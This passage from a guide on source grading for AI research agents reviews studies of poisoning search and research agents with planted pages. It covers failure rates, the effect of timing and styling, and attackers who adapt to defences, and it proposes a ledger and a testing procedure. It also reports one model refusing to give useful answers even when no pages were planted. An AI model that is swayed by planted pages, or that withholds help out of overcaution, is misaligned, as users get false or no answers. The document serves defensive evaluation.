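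The checklist still had serious drawbacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave good evidence much less weight, and Qwen and OLMo gave the impossible statistics more weight than before. The checklist also listed the errors to expect, and an agent won't usually have such a list. When an error can be checked with a formula, an agent would do better to recalculate the figure with ordinary software. Calculating the width of a confidence interval takes one line of code, and the result doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt.

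### Grades the model already has

Training on text about thousands of publishers predisposes a model to trust some sources more than others. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, asked three models to rate 2,302 English-language news outlets from their home pages and compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings. The models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B, are now old.

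The three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 33% of them. About half the outlets in the test were unreliable. If only one in ten were, about three-quarters of GPT-4o mini's rejections would be mistakes, even if it caught every unreliable outlet. All three models also wrongly rejected right-leaning reliable outlets more often than other reliable outlets.

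The models rated outlets nearly as well from the web address alone. On a combined measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.85 with the home page and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The ratings therefore seem to be based mostly on reputations learned in training. A reputation is a reasonable starting point for a letter grade, but it can't show that a site changed owners last month, and the model won't have one for a site that wasn't in its training data.

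A model's stated preferences are also a poor guide to its behaviour. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 older open models two conflicting facts from invented sources. Most favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The researchers also asked the models directly which kind of source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction.

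Repeating a less credible source's claim could be enough to make those models favor it over a more credible source's claim. Fine-tuning reduced this effect by up to 79%. Most of the newer models in the binder test gave little weight to repetition, so the problem may be diminishing, although Claude Opus 4.7 still showed it.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied real names instead, using 12 mostly small models such as GPT-4.1-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They attached different publishers, journals or shops to items with the same content and asked the models which item was better. Some preferences make sense. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers.

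Other source preferences are harder to defend. In a test with news stories about 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names changed which stories the models picked, and telling the models not to favour any source had little effect or made the bias worse. The models also treated similar-looking names alike, which could help impostors. A source can lose the benefit of its reputation when its name appears in a different form. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its handle on X.

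*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in newer models that ran their own web searches. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, looked for products, hotels and research papers. Most preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia, even when the hotels met the same requirements.

In some pairs, one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and the model selected only one of the two. It chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it avoided. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. This difference is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same runs to decide which sites each model preferred. A cleaner experiment swapped the two items' sites without changing their text. GPT-5.6-Luna then chose a product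 27 percentage points more often when it appeared under a preferred shop's name.

It is sometimes reasonable to favour an item because of its source. If a page leaves out the price, the shop's reputation is some evidence of what the price might be. Song and colleagues found that models reason this way, and that giving both products the same price reduced the preference in all five models they tested. But reputation should fill a gap in the evidence, not outweigh a requirement the agent has already checked.

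Training can create such a preference by accident. The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products in which an invented shop sold the better product in 80% of pairs. The models then chose that shop's product in 70% to 75% of pairs where the two were equally good.

Telling the models that the web address had no relation to price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap cut the preference by 7 to 23 points, though that only replaces one assumption with another. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore news brands failed, but telling GPT-4.1-Nano to look for a low price raised its choice of the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%. Telling a model what to weigh seems more effective than telling it what to disregard. If a source's name must not matter, the software should remove it before the model grades the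 claim.

### Which faults do human analysts share?

People also let a source's grade affect the grade they give its claim, as Samet's captains did. Like models, analysts can fail to use a fact they recognise as useful. Those with ACH training got better at spotting useful evidence but did not become more accurate. Models may have picked up some of these habits from human writing and human ratings, but nobody has shown this directly.

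People probably share models' tendency to be impressed by statistics, too. Pradhan and Goley cite experiments in which a meaningless equation made non-experts rate research more highly and irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing. They suggest that people, unlike models, stop being impressed once the precision is obviously impossible. But they didn't test their chats on people, and few readers would know the lowest p-value that a trial with 14 regions can produce.

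Models differ most clearly from human analysts in how uniformly they can behave. GPT-6 Sol switched sides in all 300 binder cases and Qwen3.8-27B in none, while a group of analysts would have been split. Uniform behaviour makes a fault easier to find, but an undetected fault will recur in every report the agent writes.

Different models also tend to prefer the same sites. For 10 of the 12 most common sites in Song and colleagues' searches, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. Averaging several models' answers therefore won't remove a preference they all have.

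A model's behavior can also change sharply when its maker releases a new version, whereas an analyst's habits rarely change overnight. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, the swap effect rose from 6 points to 100, and the effect of repeating a report went from +3 to −23. Users therefore have to recheck whether an agent follows its grading rules after every model update, even if the rules haven't changed.

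## Assembling the procedure and testing it with planted sources

A builder should put as much of the procedure as possible into ordinary software, which behaves the same way every time, because a model update can change how an agent applies a grading rule. Models still have to judge whether a page's claim makes sense, because software can't, and a person should make a few of the decisions. The software, the models and the person all need to work from one shared record.

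### The source ledger

The ledger has one row for each claim on each page.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact sentence and the question it bears on |
| Page | Address, retrieval time, saved copy and the query that found it |
| Origin | Who first reported the claim and how they know, or "origin not reached" |
| Group | Other pages that share the origin or that one party could have written |
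| Grades | A letter, a number and a sentence of reasons |
| Weights | How likely an honest source would be to report this if it is true and if it is false, and the chance of control |
| Beneficiary | Who gains if readers believe the claim |
| New criteria | Any measure or subtask that the page introduced |
| Suspicion | Open or closed, and what evidence would clear the page |
| Status | Current, corrected or withdrawn, and the date of the last check |
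| Dependents | Every conclusion that uses the claim |

The CIA lacked the last field when it recalled Curveball's reports and could not list the papers that relied on them. Luo and colleagues also want reports to include publishers' identities and pages' edit histories, so that readers can follow the evidence behind each conclusion.

An agent that reads 200 pages can't fill in every field for every sentence. It should record the claim, page and origin for anything it might use, and complete the row only when a conclusion depends on the claim.

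### Dividing the work

An agent that weighs evidence well can still fail if it stops collecting evidence too soon. *DRNOISE* (2026) describes a test with 100 questions, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single record contained the answer, so the agent had to combine several. The researchers then added one false document that directly stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without the false document.

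In one run with the false document, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of the 100 questions correctly. When the researchers gave it the false document and all the true records at once, it answered 91 correctly. It could therefore weigh the evidence, but it stopped early when it had to search for itself. With the false document, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the model found a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45.

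Even a small chance of stopping early before each search can make an agent wrong most of the time. Suppose an agent needs four more searches to refute a false claim and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one. It will give the false answer 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time, even if it always answers correctly once it has the refutation. A larger search budget doesn't help, because the agent stops before using the budget it already has.

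*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo et al., 2025) found this pattern after adding one unreliable page to real search results. GPT-4.1-mini produced the harmful answer about 74% of the time, whether it was allowed three, six or nine searches. When the software made it use its full allowance, the rate fell to 50%, 44% and 37% respectively. Software should therefore set a minimum number of searches for any claim that a conclusion depends on.

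A model that sees only one page at a time should judge each page. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to filter each page before the agent read it. The filter caught 44% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the rate of harmful answers, while a warning in the agent's prompt had little effect. But little effort had gone into making most of the caught pages look genuine, so the filter would probably do worse against a careful opponent.

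For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,933 misleading documents for 100 research tasks, keeping only those that five models with web search all flagged as false. When three of the same models ran research agents, a single document led the agents to adopt the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. A focused check therefore caught documents that often misled a full research run, but because of how the documents were selected, the result doesn't show how often such checks work in general.

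Timing also mattered. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when they arrived just before writing. Software should therefore keep new pages out of the writing stage until they have gone through the same checks as earlier pages.

A different model should review the draft. Chen and colleagues had models rate, from 0 to 1, the credibility of their own answers to consumer-technology questions after successful attacks. The models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while an outside model rated the same answers 0.30. The reviewer also needs its own search service. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check each finished report claim by claim, but it searched the same contaminated results. Between 20% and 58% of reports still contained the false conclusion.

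The table shows how the work might be divided and how good the evidence is for each choice.

| Step | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce a minimum number of searches | Software | Tested on GPT-4.1-mini |
| Count origins, cap weights and combine the odds | Software | Inferred; the arithmetic is sound but the inputs are estimates |
| Pass a withdrawal on to every dependent conclusion | Software | Inferred from the Iraq cases |
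| Judge one page's claim | Model that sees only that page | Partly tested; missed over half of unreliable pages |
| Weigh the evidence by a written rule | Model that reads the ledger | Tested on three Qwen models, with mixed results |
| Compare explanations and review the draft | Second model | Inferred from models' leniency towards their own answers |
| Set the criteria, decide how much risk to accept, telephone a laboratory | Person | Inferred |

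This evidence comes from different agents, so it doesn't show that the steps work together. A written rule also has to be specific. In the *DRNOISE* test, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28. An instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67, but the researchers wrote that instruction knowing what the false documents looked like.

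The agent should rarely interrupt a person, because someone who gets 50 questions will stop reading them. It could ask only when removing one origin would change the answer and the agent can't resolve the doubts about that origin.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a user asks whether a certain e-bike battery is safe to charge indoors overnight. The agent turns this into a testable claim that the battery has a fault that can make it overheat while charging. All figures in this example are invented. The agent starts from a 5% chance (odds of 1:19) that a battery of this kind has such a fault, and finds seven pages.

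| Page | Claim | Origin | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer magazine | One of five samples overheated | The magazine's test | B2 |
| Newspaper | Repeats the magazine's result | The magazine's test | None |
| Forum post | Photographs of a scorched battery, archived a month before the magazine's test | The owner | F3 |
| Testing site | The battery passed 500 charges without a fault | The site's test | F3 |
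| Ranking blog, video transcript and answer on a question site | Repeat the site's result | The site's test | None |

The claim that the battery is safe appears on four of the seven pages, so it would win a majority vote. But the pages have only three origins, and the procedure assigns one weight to each origin.

The software calculates the weights with the formula from the newsletter example. An honest magazine might report overheating with probability 0.6 if the fault exists and 0.02 if it doesn't. With a 1% chance that somebody controls the magazine and would have it report overheating whether or not the fault exists, the ratio is (0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01), or about 20. A ratio below one is evidence that the battery is safe.

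| Origin | Honest report if faulty | Honest report if not | Chance of control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1% | 20 |
| Forum owner | 0.5 | 0.05 | 30% | 1.9 |
| Testing site, at first | 0.3 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.46 |
| Testing site, after the deception test | 0.3 | 0.95 | 86% | 0.91 |

With the first three ratios, the chance of a fault is 49%. A mistake could cause a fire, the seller would profit from a clean result, and the answer depends on very few origins, so the agent runs the deception test on the site. It writes down in advance that a full report from an accredited laboratory would clear the site, and limits itself to three queries through a second search service.

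The first query shows that the accreditation number on the site belongs to a food laboratory, which the agent considers eight times as likely if somebody planted the page. The second shows that the other three pages appeared within two days of the site's test, which it considers three times as likely. The third finds no full report, but the agent doesn't count this separately because a site with a made-up accreditation probably wouldn't have one. The first two findings raise the odds that the page was planted from 1:4 (20%) to 24:4 (86%). The starting 20% already accounts for the site's sales commission, so the agent doesn't count that motive again.

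The false number is the first entry in the site's record, and it lowers the site's reliability grade from F to E. The claim's credibility grade stays at 3 because four of the magazine's samples also passed. The site's result now hardly affects the odds, and the chance of a fault rises to 65%.

| How the agent treats the four pages that call the battery safe | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| Four honest, independent tests | 2% |
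| One honest test | 40% |
| One test, with a 20% chance of control | 49% |
| One test, with an 86% chance of control | 65% |

Counting origins accounts for most of the correction. The deception test changes the advice much less, because few people would charge a battery indoors overnight at 40% either.

The software then removes each origin in turn. Without the testing site the chance is 67%, without the forum owner 49%, and without the magazine only 8%. The agent's report might read:

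> I advise against charging this battery indoors unattended. It is likely (about 65%) to have a fault that can make it overheat. The main evidence is a consumer magazine's test, in which one of five samples overheated. An owner also posted photographs of a scorched battery before that test, but the wrong charger could have caused the damage. Four other pages call the battery safe, but all four rely on one site, which gives an accreditation number that belongs to another laboratory. My confidence is low because the answer depends on the magazine's test. A second laboratory test or a recall notice would change this estimate.

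If the magazine later withdraws its test, the software finds the conclusions that depend on it, removes the newspaper's article along with the test, and marks the 65% as out of date. The agent should then search again before it tells anyone the battery is safe.

### What earlier tests found

The published tests of planted sources report failure rates from zero to over 90%.

| Test | Systems | Planted material | What counts as failure | Result |
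|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, September and November 2025 | 17 models | One page in the first search's results | The answer contains a specified harm | 4.6% to 90.5% |
| *The Synthetic Web*, March 2026 | Six OpenAI models | One article at the top of the first results | A wrong answer | GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18% |
| Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | 13 models | One to three of ten results | The answer recommends the attacker's product | 0% to 31.4% |
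| Zhu and colleagues, July 2026 | Three models in two open-source agents | One document | The report adopts the false conclusion | 54.7% on average |

GPT-4.1-mini had the highest failure rate, which occurred when software ran one search and gave it the results. The same model failed 77.8% of the time when it chose its own searches and 57.4% of the time in a deep research set-up, so these rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in that test.

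Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* shows that a planted page is much more likely to mislead an agent that is certain to see it. Salesforce gave two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, very hard questions for which it had prepared false answers. When it put a false page directly into the search results, the models gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. When the larger model had to find the page among more than 100,000 others, it gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time. An attacker who didn't know the exact question might write pages that each covered only one fact from it, and such pages still succeeded 18.5% of the time.

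The choice of cases also affects the rates. Dong and colleagues kept only cases that had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B. Salesforce took its false answers from mistakes other models had made, and its larger model got only 21.9% of the questions right even with no planted pages. For reasons like these, comparing rates from different tests is not a sound way to rank models. Most of the models are also no longer current.

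The direction of an effect is easier to compare across tests, and planted pages didn't make agents more careful in any of them. In the synthetic web, GPT-5 used its search and reading tools 6.5 times per question without the false article and 6.6 times with it. Salesforce's models searched less and became more confident. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a poor signal for deciding when to check further.

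*The Synthetic Web* attributes the failures partly to the false article's position at the top of the results, but tests only that position. When Zhu and colleagues varied the position, adoption was 66.2% at the front of the list and 64.5% at the back. Position is unlikely to be the main cause, at least for newer agents that read most of what they retrieve.

Appearance seems to matter more. In Zhu and colleagues' test, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61% of reports when the document looked like a research paper, 53% for a blog, 44% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. In the *DRNOISE* test, of the questions GPT-5.4 could otherwise answer, it switched to the false answer on 84% when the claim appeared in a trade review and 54% when it appeared in a hedged forum post. Removing a page's layout and academic styling before a model grades the claim might help, though neither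 test included this step.

People found the synthetic web's questions much easier, answering 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it, although the sample was small. Someone who checked the sources could therefore answer the questions.

### How to test the procedure

A test should run the same question twice on the same saved pages, once with the planted pages added and once without them. The clean run, without the planted pages, shows whether the agent would have made the mistake anyway. In Zhu and colleagues' clean runs, no report reached the false conclusion, so the planted documents must have caused the failures.

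The planted pages should also improve in stages while the false claim stays the same, as in the HAE-GEO test by Bi and colleagues. Crude pages are much easier to resist than those an agent will face from a paid vendor.

Next, the testers should let an attacking team read the procedure. The team revises its planted pages after each failed attempt, and the testers report how the team's success rate changes with the number of attempts. The team would probably try to fool this ledger by making one origin look like two, or by supplying the evidence needed to clear a suspicion.

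The test also needs honest sources that look suspicious, such as a new laboratory with a correct result, the only witness to a real event, or a small firm whose product has no reviews. Chen and colleagues' smaller test with add-ons for the agent program OpenClaw shows why. When three planted pages promoted an invented add-on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to recommend it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten. But Claude also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases with no planted pages, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible one every time. A test with only planted pages would have missed this and made Claude seem the safer choice.

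Claude was also more cautious when the stakes were higher. When the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the add-on would only read information, Claude stopped rejecting the real program, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. The honest cases should therefore include some in which a mistake would have serious consequences.

Dong and colleagues found that only 4.3% of 8,933 top search results came from content farms or similar sites. At that rate, an agent that wrongly rejected 5% of honest pages would reject more honest pages than the total number of bad ones.

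Testers should report six measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of runs in which the model saw the planted claim, whether in a search snippet or on a page |
| Endorsement | Share of exposed runs whose final answer accepts or recommends the claim, even weakly |
| Verification | Share of exposed runs in which the agent looked for independent evidence, with a separate count of how often it found any |
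| Recovery | Of the runs in which the agent accepted the claim along the way, the share in which it then checked the claim and dropped it |
| Usefulness | Share of clean runs with the right answer, and share of honest but unusual sources that the agent wrongly rejected |
| Cost | Extra searches, tokens, time and questions to a person |

Endorsement and recovery rates depend on which runs are counted in the denominator. Suppose a planted claim reaches the model in 60 of 100 runs. The agent accepts the claim partway through 24 of them, checks it in nine of those 24, and drops it in six. In the other 18, it endorses the claim. The endorsement rate is then 18% of all runs but 30% of exposed runs. The recovery rate is six out of 24, or 25%. Bi and colleagues divide only by the runs in which the agent found independent evidence after accepting the claim. If it found such evidence in all nine checks,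 their method would give a recovery rate of 67%, which wouldn't show that the agent usually didn't check.

A planted page can also influence an answer that doesn't endorse it. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1. When the planted pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the product still moved by at least 0.3. Testers should therefore compare the whole answer with the clean one, as well as checking the final recommendation.

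The test should cover the complete agent, because the surrounding software can make one model harder to fool and another easier. When Chen and colleagues moved three models from their own simple test agent to OpenClaw, a single fake institutional page succeeded less often against two of them, but its success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose by 32 percentage points.

Small tests can't establish that an agent is safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed nothing in Chen and colleagues' 264 attack runs, but a true endorsement rate of about 1% could still produce that result. A tester needs about 200 runs of each version to reliably distinguish a 20% rate from a 10% rate, or somewhat fewer if the runs are paired.

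### What nobody has tested

The survey by Luo and colleagues covers 34 security studies of research agents and related search systems, from January 2023 to September 2026. Researchers in these studies never poisoned a commercial research product from end to end, which would mean publishing a page, letting the product find it and checking the finished report. The main obstacle is ethical, because false pages on the live web can mislead real users. Nineteen of the studies used simulated or offline collections of pages.

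Zhu and colleagues came fairly close to the full test with Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. But they supplied the documents as local files, so Gemini didn't have to find them. It may also be reasonable for an agent to trust files from its user more than a page from a stranger. A vendor could run the full test safely by pointing its own product at a private copy of the web.

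Fourteen of the 34 studies evaluated a defence, and eight of those relied on prompts or on detecting surface features. Almost none let an attacker adapt to a defence it knew about. Luo and colleagues tested their own provenance tagging this way, and a second planted guide removed most of its benefit, so published results for other defences are probably too favourable. Only one study measured how much an attack adds to the agent's costs, although an opponent could try to make the agent waste its budget on checks.

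None of the studies examined an attacker who controls the search service, the software that fetches pages or another tool the agent depends on. This gap affects the procedure because the deception test uses a second search service to check the first one's results. If both services buy their results from the same company, one attacker could alter both. The ledger should therefore record which company supplied each page, and the software should group pages by supplier as well as by origin when it looks for a single point of failure.
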